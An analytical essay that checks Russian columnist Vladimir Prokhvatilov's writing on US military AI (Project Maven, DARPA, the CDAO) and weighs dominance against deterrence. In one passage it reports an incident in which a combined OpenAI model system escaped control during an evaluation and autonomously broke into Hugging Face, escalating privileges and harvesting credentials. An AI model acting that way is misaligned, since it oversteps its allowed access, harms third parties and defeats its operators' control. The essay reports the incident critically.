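# Vladimir Prokhvatilov on Pentagon and DARPA artificial intelligence programs as a bid for US dominance

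## Who is Vladimir Prokhvatilov, and which US programs does he write about?

Vladimir Prokhvatilov is a Russian columnist who writes about American technology and its military uses. His columns appear on fondsk.ru, the Russian-language site of the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Moscow publisher of commentary on world affairs that the United States put under sanctions in 2021. He covers the programs through which the Pentagon, the US defense department (which the current administration calls the Department of War), develops and uses artificial intelligence. The best known is Project Maven, which helps commanders find and rank targets. Others come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, which funds early military research.

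These programs can be read together as a bid for dominance, meaning a lasting military superiority that lets one state impose its will on its rivals. Dominance is a stronger aim than deterring an attack or keeping pace with Russia and China, either of which can also lead a government to spend heavily on military AI.

Three columns under Prokhvatilov's byline, all from July to September 2026, deal with American AI. None of them has Project Maven, a DARPA project or a Pentagon AI office as its subject. This is too little evidence to say confidently that he regards Maven or DARPA as tools of American hegemony, though two of the three columns lean in that direction.

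### The signed columns

The bylines give Prokhvatilov's name and a link to an author page, but no job title, degree or employer. They don't show whether he has inside knowledge of the Pentagon.

The earliest of the three columns is *В США протестировали кибератаку стаями ИИ-моделей* (2026), or "The US Has Tested a Cyberattack by Swarms of AI Models", which fondsk.ru published on 28 July. Prokhvatilov recounts a break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, data sets and code. An autonomous AI system found and exploited weak points, raised its own access rights, moved through the internal network and collected login credentials, all without human involvement. Hugging Face relied mainly on its own AI to detect and analyse the attack, but could not trace the source. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the attacking system was its own experiment,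 which combined several of its models and had got out of control.

Prokhvatilov mentions the Pentagon only once in this story, when he calls OpenAI its largest contractor. He gives no source for the ranking, and Lockheed Martin has long held that place by value of contracts. A reader who sees only his headline, "The US Has Tested a Cyberattack", could also easily think that a weapon had been tested. The OpenAI notice he links to classifies the incident as model evaluation, so some kind of test was under way, but losing control of a model while evaluating it is different from testing a weapon.

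On 7 September fondsk.ru published *В США используют ИИ для манипулирования сознанием человечества* (2026), "AI Is Being Used in the US to Manipulate the Mind of Humanity". Prokhvatilov starts from a document by Fred Cohen, the American computer scientist who introduced the term "computer virus" in 1984. Cohen describes what he calls cognometrics, which would extend psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, to anything that can count as a cognitive system, including animals, computer networks and groups of people, in order to predict and explain its behaviour. The document lists fields where such research is already under way, including intelligence and counterintelligence, political influence campaigns, education and the control of mass disorder.

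Prokhvatilov presents the document as a patent published on 13 August, but the number in his link has the US patent office's format for published applications (the year, then seven digits), so it was a patent application, not a granted patent. The military connection is also weaker than the headline suggests. The column's summary describes a future danger, in which the American military can automate the manipulation of behaviour with AI and people may discover that the most dangerous viruses no longer target computers, while the headline uses the present tense. Naming intelligence work as a field of application does not show that any intelligence service, or the Pentagon, uses the invention.

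The third column, of 16 September, is *Что стоит за призывом крупнейших американских разработчиков ИИ затормозить его развитие* (2026), "What Lies Behind the Call by the Largest American AI Developers to Slow Its Development". It concerns an essay published four days earlier by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted independent monitoring of AI models, rules within the industry and global limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea, and President Trump criticised it. Prokhvatilov says recent incidents with autonomous AI agents helped prompt the call, and he writes in the subheading that Trump is against it for now but that everything may change. Fondsk.ru filed the column under economics. The heads of the leading firms were asking to go slower, which does not fit easily with a simple picture of the American state and industry pursuing military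 supremacy together.

In all three pieces, Prokhvatilov works from public documents: Hugging Face's incident report and OpenAI's statement in July, and the patent listing and Amodei's essay in September. These sources are easy to check, but what he infers from them about the Pentagon needs the most checking.

A fourth piece may be his. *США признали наличие у них orбитального оружия* (2026), "The US Has Admitted to Having Orbital Weapons", appeared on fondsk.ru on 20 September. The file name of its picture contains a misspelt form of his surname, which suggests that he wrote the article but does not confirm it. The article reports a statement by the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, that the United States has orbital weapons which will allow it to control outer space. Control of space would bear directly on US dominance, but the article is not about AI, and without a confirmed byline it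 cannot count as evidence of what Prokhvatilov thinks.

### The Strategic Culture Foundation

Fondsk.ru runs news, politics, economics, history and opinion, with standing sections on the war in Ukraine, Russia's relations with Africa, a "crisis in Europe", Orthodoxy and colonialism "yesterday and today". Its articles on AI vary a good deal. In July 2026 the site carried *Страсти вокруг ИИ в США* (2026), "Passions over AI in the US". According to its summary, Washington's doctrine is that the world AI market should belong exclusively to American business, a claim that could be tested against trade policy. In August the site carried *«Мировая закулиса»* (2026), "The World Backstage", an essay on a hidden elite. Its summary describes the internet as an effective means of persuading people that AI is a god they must obey, and those who built it as "artists" whom this elite had sent on stage.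 It is hard to see what evidence could count against that claim. Neither article is evidence of Prokhvatilov's own opinions, but readers who find his columns through the site see them alongside articles like these.

The foundation also has an English-language site. In its mission statement there, quoted in Euromaidan Press's *An Unfounded Foundation*, the foundation promises to "broaden and diversify expert discussion by focusing on hidden aspects of international politics". Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet and not a neutral observer, describes the site as a Russian-run imitation of a Western think tank. The US State Department made a similar charge in a 2020 report on Russian disinformation and named the foundation's president as Yuri Prokofiev, who led the Moscow organisation of the Soviet Communist Party in its last years and sat in the Politburo.

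On 15 April 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the foundation, as part of a larger set of measures over Russian interference in the 2020 presidential election. The Treasury alleged that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, controls the foundation through its department for influence operations. It also alleged that the foundation had spread false stories about American officials involved in the election, given conspiracy theorists a wider audience and tried to hide its journal's Russian origin. The sanctions freeze any assets the foundation has within US reach and forbid Americans to do business with it. The Treasury did not publish the intelligence behind its conclusions.

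The charge of hiding a Russian origin hardly applies to Prokhvatilov's columns, which are in Russian, on a site with a Russian address, for readers who know where it comes from. The charge that the SVR directs the site matters more. If it is true, fondsk.ru would have reason to publish articles about American hegemony whether or not the Pentagon was seeking it, so the appearance of such an article there is almost no evidence that its thesis is correct. Much the same holds if the SVR has no hand in the site and its editors simply have a settled view of the United States. In either case, the site is likely to run columns on incidents that suit its view and may never mention those that don't.

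None of this settles whether a given statement is true. Hugging Face did publish an incident report, and that would be true even if a Russian intelligence officer had chosen the topic. The Treasury is also an interested party, since it is part of the government whose conduct the site attacks, and its allegations concern the foundation, not Prokhvatilov personally. It is sensible to check each claim against the documents, without counting its appearance on the site as evidence for or against it.

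### The American programs and offices

The United States created DARPA in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite. The agency funds early, high-risk research, mostly by paying companies and universities for projects lasting a few years, and does not field weapons itself. Even when a project works, the army, the navy or another service still has to adopt it, and many are never adopted. A DARPA announcement is therefore much stronger evidence of the capabilities the Pentagon wants than of those it has.

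One DARPA idea relevant to US dominance is Mosaic Warfare, in which commanders would combine many cheap crewed and uncrewed systems as the situation requires. One might carry a sensor, for example, and another a missile. Forces are usually built around a few very expensive aircraft and ships, each designed to do many things. In Mosaic Warfare, if the enemy destroys one system, another takes its place. The idea depends on AI because no human staff could match so many systems to so many tasks at the speed of a battle.

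Project Maven began in April 2017 as an effort to analyse drone footage with machine learning, when the Pentagon was collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. It has since grown into a system for targeting and battle management. *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven* (2026), a report by the Russian business outlet BFM.ru on the system's use in Ukraine, describes how the software gathers data from different sensors, recognises objects in it, estimates how great a threat each one poses and works out which weapons could strike it. It also cites Dmitry Kornev, a Russian military analyst, who says Ukraine uses the products of Palantir, the American company that supplies much of Maven's software, to try out new programs in combat.

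Maven is the leading example of AI-enabled command and control. "Command and control" is the military term for how commanders learn what is happening, decide and pass on orders. In the AI-enabled form, software combines data from many sensors and proposes targets or courses of action, which a commander accepts or rejects. A newer example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 28 June 2026. Vladimir Ovchinsky, another Russian columnist, who writes for the newspaper *Zavtra*, describes it in *Пентагон в сетях ИИ* ("The Pentagon in the Nets of AI", 2026) as a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He writes that they will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and generate target options for commanders within seconds. Much of the dispute over such systems is about how long a human then spends considering the options.

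The Pentagon set up the Joint AI Center (JAIC) in 2018 as its central office for putting AI to use across the services. The JAIC's early work included predicting when helicopters would need repair, mapping wildfires, and tasks closer to combat. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it into a new body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the JAIC's work and also became responsible for the Pentagon's data, on which the AI depends.

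Outside the CDAO, DARPA runs its own research, the military services buy their own systems, and the Pentagon recruits engineers directly for AI work. According to Ovchinsky, the Pentagon opened a campaign called War Force on 30 June 2026 to hire several hundred young programmers for two years each, most of them in Washington, to help carry out its strategy for adopting AI faster.

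## What does he say about the programs, and is it accurate?

Prokhvatilov's signed columns are not about the Pentagon's AI programs, so they can't be used to judge his accuracy on Maven, the JAIC, DARPA or command and control. The claims he does make are mostly right when he recounts an event and less reliable when he labels it. The programs have a public record, including some figures for speed and error, and any argument that they lead to American dominance has to start with that record.

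### The July column, claim by claim

The July column on the Hugging Face break-in is the easiest to check, because Prokhvatilov links to both of the company documents behind it. His account of the events is accurate. It comes straight from those documents, down to the name of one of the OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and both had been published by 28 July, when the column appeared. His OpenAI link goes to the company's own Russian-language page, which leaves less room for mistranslation. The column also contains a stray link to a Telegram channel, where he may have first seen the story.

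His wording is less precise when he quotes Hugging Face. In his Russian version, an autonomous system of agents "wholly initiated" the intrusion, and his subheading adds that no people took part in it. That is true of the break-in itself but misleading about how it began, because people at OpenAI had set up the experiment before the models did something nobody had asked them to do. "Carried out" would fit both companies' accounts.

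The word "swarms" in the headline and the description of OpenAI as the Pentagon's largest contractor are his own or his editors'. OpenAI had written of a combination of models, so "swarms" is a mild exaggeration, since several agents working together could loosely count as a swarm. The Russian word for "largest", *крупнейший*, can also mean "very large", so he may have meant the weaker claim, but that doesn't hold up well either. In June 2025 the CDAO gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and a month later it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. Lockheed Martin takes in tens of billions of dollars a year from the Pentagon. Palantir would have been a better example of an AI company with a large role at the Pentagon. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes the fast-growing share of defense revenue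 that goes to Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril.

"The largest" is therefore wrong, and "a very large" is exaggerated. This matters more than most ranking errors because the phrase is the column's only link between the break-in and the American military.

### The September columns

In his 16 September column, Prokhvatilov correctly identifies who called for a slowdown and who criticised it. He also quotes Amodei at some length on the risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic upheaval. He correctly uses the word "slow" in his first sentence, but later writes that Amodei wants developers to "make a pause" in building up their models' capabilities. Amodei's title was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and pacing something means controlling its speed, not necessarily stopping it. Amodei opposed a general pause in the sequel, published in November.

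He also describes Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as the three largest American AI companies. The first two belong on the list, but Google has a much better claim to third place than xAI, which by then was part of Musk's SpaceX. The exaggeration is small and doesn't concern the Pentagon.

In the 7 September column, Prokhvatilov confuses Cohen's patent application with a patent, which was already an error when the column appeared. The warning about automated manipulation is a prediction, and there is no record to check it against.

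### Project Maven

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven in a memo of 26 April 2017. Its narrow first job was to find objects of interest in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. It used ordinary supervised learning. People drew and labelled boxes around the vehicles, buildings and persons in many thousands of images, and engineers trained a model on these images until it could do the same. The first version covered 38 classes of object. An analyst still had to decide what a labelled truck, for example, was doing and whether it mattered.

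Google supplied some of the technology, but most of its employees did not learn this until March 2018. Within weeks, more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the company to leave the program, and some resigned. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. In June 2018 its managers told staff they would not renew the contract, which ran out in 2019. So Google did withdraw after the protest, but it finished the work it had agreed to do, and the program continued without it.

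Palantir became the main supplier. Its product, the Maven Smart System, does much more than label video. A user can select a detected object on a map, nominate it as a target and pass it on for approval. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, by which time Maven had more than 20,000 users.

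On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders that the Maven system would become a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a program with its own continuing place in the budget. The Reuters story *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says* describes the decision as locking in long-term use across the US military. Feinberg also moved responsibility for Maven to the CDAO from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. A writer who called Maven an experiment in 2018 was right at the time, but that description has been out of date since March 2026.

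The best public figures on how well Maven works come from the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested it in a long series of exercises. Bloomberg published some of these figures in 2024, and others appear in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University.

| Measure | Without Maven | With Maven | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks identified correctly | 84% (human analysts) | about 60%; under 30% in snow | Bloomberg |
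| Targets one officer could approve in an hour | 30 | 80 | Bloomberg |
| Staff for a targeting cell of similar output | about 2,000 (Iraq war, 2003) | about 20 | Probasco |

By these figures, Maven makes targeting much faster and needs far fewer people, but it is worse than a trained analyst at recognising a tank. Its drop in accuracy in snow reflects a common problem in machine learning, that models do badly on scenes unlike those they learned from. The recognition figures predate 2024 and the software has very likely improved since, but the Pentagon has not regularly published newer ones. At thirty targets an hour, an officer has two minutes for each, and at eighty, 45 seconds. Other people will have worked on the target before it reaches that officer, but those 45 seconds may be all the time the last person has to catch a mistake.

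Maven's largest known test in combat began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Washington Post reported in early March that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. Maven alone can't account for that number, since planners had prepared for such a war for years and would have had many targets on file.

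The reports from Iran contain much more about volume than accuracy. In one serious error that is publicly known, a strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, killing well over a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found that the strike happened because officers used outdated data that still treated the building as part of the naval base next door. The people briefed on the inquiry thought human error was a more likely explanation than new technology. The case is still relevant to Maven, because a system that ranks and distributes targets faster will also process wrong database entries faster, leaving people less time to notice them.

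### The Joint AI Center

The JAIC was less powerful than its name suggests. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, created it in June 2018. The services had to consult it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but it did not own most of those projects. Maven stayed with the Pentagon's intelligence staff, although the general who ran Maven, Jack Shanahan (no relation), became the JAIC's first director.

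In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, found that the Pentagon had not given the new center the authority, money or knowledge of other offices' work that it needed for its task. Congress later strengthened the JAIC, which from 2020 turned from disaster relief and helicopter maintenance towards combat. That May it signed a contract with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, worth up to $800 million over five years, to support AI for warfighting. In 2021, it would have been accurate to write that the center's main interest was now war.

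Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the merger in December 2021, and the CDAO was fully operational by June 2022. It absorbed the JAIC, the Pentagon's chief data officer, a data platform called Advana and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers. Its first head, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and ForkLog's *Pentagon to accelerate modernization of its technology arm* (2022) reports his promise to speed up that modernization. In August 2025 the Pentagon put the CDAO under Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Any text that treats the JAIC as a working office after mid-2022 is out of date, though the mistake would be minor because the work continued under another name.

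### DARPA's projects

Mosaic Warfare is a way of designing and combining forces, so nobody can point to a Mosaic Warfare system in service. Treating an idea like this as a weapon is the usual mistake about DARPA's work. Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, an article for the agency's 60th anniversary, presents the concept as one for "combatant commanders of the future". A later report for DARPA, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare*, recommended that the US military adopt the idea, which is good evidence that it had not yet done so. The report's main argument was that American forces depend on single points of failure, such as a critical data link, which an advanced enemy could attack.

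Parts of the Mosaic Warfare idea have gone further. Older military systems often can't exchange data because each uses its own message format, and the usual remedy is to make everyone adopt a common standard, which takes years. STITCHES, a DARPA software tool, lets each system keep its format. It uses a map of known formats and the conversions between them to find a route from one system to another, then writes the connecting code. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible, told Breaking Defense in 2020 that this took about 45 minutes in early trials, in which military operators chose the combinations of systems. The Air Force used STITCHES that August in a large exercise for its battle management program. The tool is closer to automatic programming than to the learned image recognition in Maven, though Breaking Defense describes it as artificial intelligence. Citing STITCHES as proof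 that Mosaic Warfare exists would be an exaggeration, but it is better evidence than the concept alone.

DARPA's best-known AI result is in air combat. In August 2020 a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights. The simulation gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has. DARPA then moved the work to a modified F-16, the X-62A, and in September 2023 AI flew it in close combat manoeuvres against a crewed F-16. This was an advance on the simulator, but it was still an experiment. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, and DARPA has not disclosed which side won.

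In its coverage of a 2026 DARPA project, the Ukrainian site InternetUA announced on 12 October that the United States would create container systems to launch swarms of 500 drones, and wrote that DARPA had ordered the development work. The story is based on a request for information from April, in which DARPA asked companies how they might keep small and medium drones in robotic shipping containers that would store, charge, launch and recover them. A request for information does not commission any work. The site explains this fairly well further down: DARPA has set out only basic requirements, will first assess the concept, may then award small contracts for preliminary designs, and has given no timetable. But the headline is wrong about the stage the work has reached. The site publishes from a country at war with Russia and armed in part by the United States, so Russian columnists are evidently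 not the only ones who exaggerate American military technology.

### Command and control

The Pentagon has wanted for years to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services, so that a navy radar, for example, could guide an army missile. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its spending on this or measure its progress, and that the services were largely working separately. Anyone who described American command and control at that date as a single, finished, AI-run network would have been wrong. Maven has since come closest to providing such a network.

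The US Air Force has tested AI planning software against human teams in exercises that gave both the same problems. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025 that in an early test the software produced ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while the human team took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force reported that in a later experiment 97% of the best software's plans were tactically sound. The human teams took 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were sound. These are strong results, but they come from a controlled setting in which the organisers knew what a sound plan looked like. In a real battle the data may be false or missing, and the enemy will try to falsify or hide it.

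Agent Network, a set of tools that the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is meant to bring this kind of speed to targeting. It is one of seven projects that the Pentagon presented in January with its new AI strategy, and the main contractors are Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. Ovchinsky quotes the Pentagon's assurance that the network does not select or strike targets automatically and that commanders keep control of every decision. A column that called it an autonomous weapon would contradict that description. But having a human decide is not enough to show that the network is harmless, since the human chooses from a list that the software has drawn up.

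Ovchinsky also relays several doubts of varying strength, mostly from the American trade press. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models can't reliably do tasks above a certain complexity. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, roughly in proportion to N² × d, where N is the length of the text and d is the size of the vectors in which the model represents it. The time hierarchy theorem in computer science guarantees that some problems need more steps than any such limit allows, so the model must sometimes get those problems wrong. The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on Agent Network, because an agent can produce more text as it works and can hand exact calculations to ordinary software. It also remains to be shown that sorting intelligence reports requires more steps than the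 limit allows.

The practical doubts are harder to answer. George Dougherty, a retired Air Force colonel who has written a book on AI and war, noted that the Pentagon's announcement gave no example of the network in use. He expects it to improve scale more than speed, because software can make many assessments in parallel where human analysts would soon be overwhelmed. A defense intelligence official from outside the program was enthusiastic about agents but admitted that tracking each one's performance is a serious problem and that managing all of them will be practically impossible. If that official is right, a commander could formally control every decision without anyone knowing how reliable the options are. The Pentagon has promised testing and oversight throughout development, but only published results could show whether that is enough.

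Russian news reports on these plans tend to make them sound more certain than they are. In August 2026 Emil Michael spoke at a Breitbart event in Washington about AI that would eventually guide the military and choose the most cost-effective weapons for it. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, drew on the Pentagon's website to report that he hopes the military will win a battle before it has begun, but wrote in its headline that the Pentagon was "confident" it could. On 26 November the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* wrote in a headline that the Pentagon intends to put AI into armoured vehicles and naval drones, but in the summary below that the American military is considering ten projects.

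The number ten is not surprising, since the GAO counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon as of April 2021. It also found that most of the AI meant for combat was still in development. Some systems have since entered use, most clearly Maven.

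## Does he show that the programs are a bid for US dominance?

Prokhvatilov does not show this. His signed columns contain parts of an argument about American power, but he never puts them together, and even together they would not support so strong a conclusion. American government documents are much better evidence, since several use the word "dominance." But the government also says it wants deterrence, and most of its AI programs would suit either aim.

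### The argument at its strongest

A sympathetic reader could combine the three columns like this:

1. OpenAI, a leading American AI company, works for the Pentagon.
2. Its models can break into computer networks without human involvement.
3. The American military will be able to use AI to automate the manipulation of people's behaviour.
4. President Trump opposes slowing the development of AI, at least for now.
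5. Therefore, the United States is seeking lasting superiority over its rivals through AI.

The first four statements follow the columns, except that "works for" replaces his mistaken phrase about the largest contractor. The fifth is the thesis about dominance, which he doesn't state outright. To reach it, he would also have to show that the Pentagon means to use these abilities against its rivals, and that the rivals won't be able to copy or counter them. Russia and China would be relevant here, but the argument includes nothing about them, no judgement on whether the bid is succeeding, and no advice to Moscow.

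The Hugging Face break-in suggests that rivals could counter such an attack. Hugging Face, a private company, detected it largely with its own AI. The company could not trace the source, which would be an advantage for any attacker. But OpenAI had lost control of the models that carried out the break-in, and a weapon its owner cannot control is a poor basis for lasting superiority.

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* would have helped this argument more. In it Amodei, whose call for a slowdown Prokhvatilov covered in September, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. That is close to a plan for dominance, though it is one executive's proposal and not American policy.

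### What American officials say they want

Washington has announced that it wants dominance in AI, so a columnist who writes this is only repeating its stated policy. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the White House's AI plan of July 2025, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, followed this policy in his memo of 9 January 2026, which set out the department's current AI strategy. He ordered it to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance" by becoming an "AI-first" force.

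But leading in AI is different from using AI to dominate other countries. A country can have the best models and chips and still be unable to make China give up its claim to Taiwan. Trump's order is about dominance in AI itself, and its reasons include prosperity and "human flourishing." Hegseth's memo is about military power, but he doesn't define "dominance" or name anything the United States would force a rival to do. Pentagon planners were also using the word about two decades before Maven, when they adopted "full spectrum dominance" as a goal in 1996.

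The orders in the memo are more informative than the slogan. Hegseth wants the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that allow "any lawful use". He writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The demand for "any lawful use" contributed to the conflict with Anthropic. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the company wanted a promise that the military would not put its Claude model in weapons that can identify and fire on targets. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Its response shows that it will accept few restrictions from suppliers, but a government worried about falling behind China might behave the same way.

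Other official documents suggest that the United States is not seeking dominance. In the National Defense Strategy, published two weeks after Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon writes that it does not aim to dominate China, only to stop China from dominating the United States and its allies. In the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the White House rejects "global domination" as an ill-fated idea. It also hopes to deter a war over Taiwan "ideally by preserving military overmatch", meaning clearly superior forces. An American official can therefore sincerely claim to want both deterrence and the superiority meant to achieve it.

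Emil Michael gave the same two answers at the Breitbart event in August 2026. Right after his remark about winning battles before they begin, he said the goal was to use AI for deterrence. Vesti quoted both remarks but put only the one about winning in its headline. Officials nearly always describe their own weapons as a deterrent, so Michael's second remark is weak evidence that deterrence is the goal. Hegseth's use of "dominance" is not conclusive either, because the word pleases this president.

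The writing on Mosaic Warfare, DARPA's idea of combining many cheap systems into one force, is just as mixed. The subtitle of Magnuson's article for DARPA is about overwhelming adversaries. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, wrote in its study of the concept that the US military should look for ways of fighting that could give it "a prolonged advantage". However, Breaking Defense's *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare* (2019) describes the purpose as blocking a Chinese strategy of striking the points on which American forces depend for information. CSBA's historical example could support either reading. The United States used nuclear weapons, and later stealth and precision weapons, to deter the Soviet Union despite its larger forces. After the Soviet collapse, the same stealth aircraft and guided bombs gave the United States a superiority that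 no other country could match for years.

### Telling dominance from deterrence

Evidence favours dominance over deterrence as the explanation only if it is more likely under dominance. The mere existence of Maven is about equally likely under both, because a state with either aim would want to find targets quickly. The same holds for much of the Pentagon's newer work. For example, in its account of the American auditors' report on ten AI projects, Vesti describes sensors that would help the army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle find and track enemy drones, which any army that expects to face drones would want.

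The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why such cases are dangerous. When a state can't tell whether a rival's weapons are defensive or offensive, it has to prepare for the worst, and its preparations then alarm the rival. Jervis called this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because anyone can copy or retrain software out of sight, and counting tanks or missiles on a satellite image doesn't show how good their targeting is.

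Some evidence would still change the ratio a lot, especially evidence of a serious American effort to find and destroy Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Russia and China rely partly on mobile launchers and submarines that would survive a first strike and could retaliate. If AI could locate all of them, Washington could threaten either country with much less fear of the response. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was secretly funding AI to help track mobile missile launchers, with one pilot project focused on North Korea.

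That report is better evidence of a bid for dominance than anything in Prokhvatilov's three columns, but even very good software would leave part of a large arsenal intact. If each launcher had a 95% chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten launchers in a small force would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred launchers, it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Russia and China both have large forces of mobile launchers, and their submarines are even harder to find.

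Willingness to accept limits is another sign, since a state that wants only to deter can usually accept limits that also bind its rivals. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported. This vote counts somewhat in favour of the dominance thesis, but Russia also voted against the resolution. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on military AI.

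How the United States has used these systems is the evidence least consistent with deterrence. Yuri Knutov, a Russian historian of air defence, writes in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Пентагон использует систему ИИ Palantir* (2026) that the American military has used Maven in Venezuela and Iran. The United States started the fighting in both cases. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, from compellence, which forces it to act. The Venezuelan operation, in which American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro, was plainly not deterrence. It also fits the National Security Strategy, in which the White House promises to restore American "preeminence in the Western Hemisphere". So there is a good case that the United States wants dominance in its own region and has used AI to pursue it. But it could overpower Venezuela long before Maven existed,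 and success there shows little about whether it could dominate Russia or China, which can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Some American programs look more like attempts to catch up with China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, because China could build more ships, missiles and soldiers' equipment than the United States. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. This shortfall counts against any claim that a bid for dominance is succeeding, but not against the claim that there is one, since a state can try for dominance and fail.

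Dominance would also take industrial capacity and skilled staff as well as software. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson argues that AI will change the basis of military power, but that much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the severe decline of their defense and industrial sectors. US naval intelligence has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's. The US government has also been inconsistent about skilled staff. Ovchinsky points out that it began Tech Force, a campaign to hire technologists, in December 2025, after dismissing thousands of its technology workers and closing several innovation offices.

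### Russian and Chinese military AI

Prokhvatilov's three columns on AI are about American AI, and he doesn't apply the same test to Russia or China. If ambitious language proved a bid for dominance, the charge would apply to Russia too. In September 2017 President Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. American officials offer a similar reassurance when they say they only want peace.

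Russia is not in a position to dominate other countries through AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports an assessment that Russia is three to five years behind the United States in generative AI, which produces text and images. The assessment appeared on the website of a Russian government-backed centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Putin has ordered the creation of a central headquarters to direct the AI industry, and his prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, announced a proposal for it in December 2025.

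The Russian military depends on foreign parts too. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that more than half of the AI-enabling components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems came from US companies. Most were commercial electronics with both civilian and military uses. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can look for targets on its own, ran on an American Nvidia processor in a Chinese-made computer.

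Russia has strong reasons to keep trying to develop military AI. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, writes in a May 2024 report (CNAS, 2024) that Russia chooses its investments in military AI based partly on American and NATO priorities and partly on the demands of the war in Ukraine. It also warns that outsiders often can't tell whether Russian forces have used the AI they talk about. Some of this work is meant to keep up with the United States, but some of it supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is hard to describe as deterrence.

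China's program is larger than Russia's and has a longer horizon. In a December 2025 paper, the US Army's Transformation and Training Command describes China's approach as strategic, global and designed to close the gap with the United States, and Russia's as aimed at tactical gains in Ukraine (T2COM, 2025). The command has an interest in presenting China as a serious threat, but independent research also suggests that China's effort is substantial. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems.

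Chinese planners have a concept much like Maven. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military describes "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network would use large data sets and AI to find weak points in an enemy's forces so that precise strikes could hit them. Mosaic Warfare is supposed to protect American forces from roughly this kind of attack. Beijing can say it is responding to the precision bombing that American forces have practised since the 1991 Gulf War. Anyone who takes Maven as proof that the United States wants dominance would have to conclude the same about China from its concept.

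Whether a military program sounds like a bid for dominance depends heavily on how it is described. In *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience* (Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovsky, 2026), three researchers at RUDN University in Moscow write that China's rise has created a need for stronger armed forces "to protect China's national interests in conflicts with developed states". An American official could describe Maven in almost the same words, replacing China with the United States.

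### Other Russian readings

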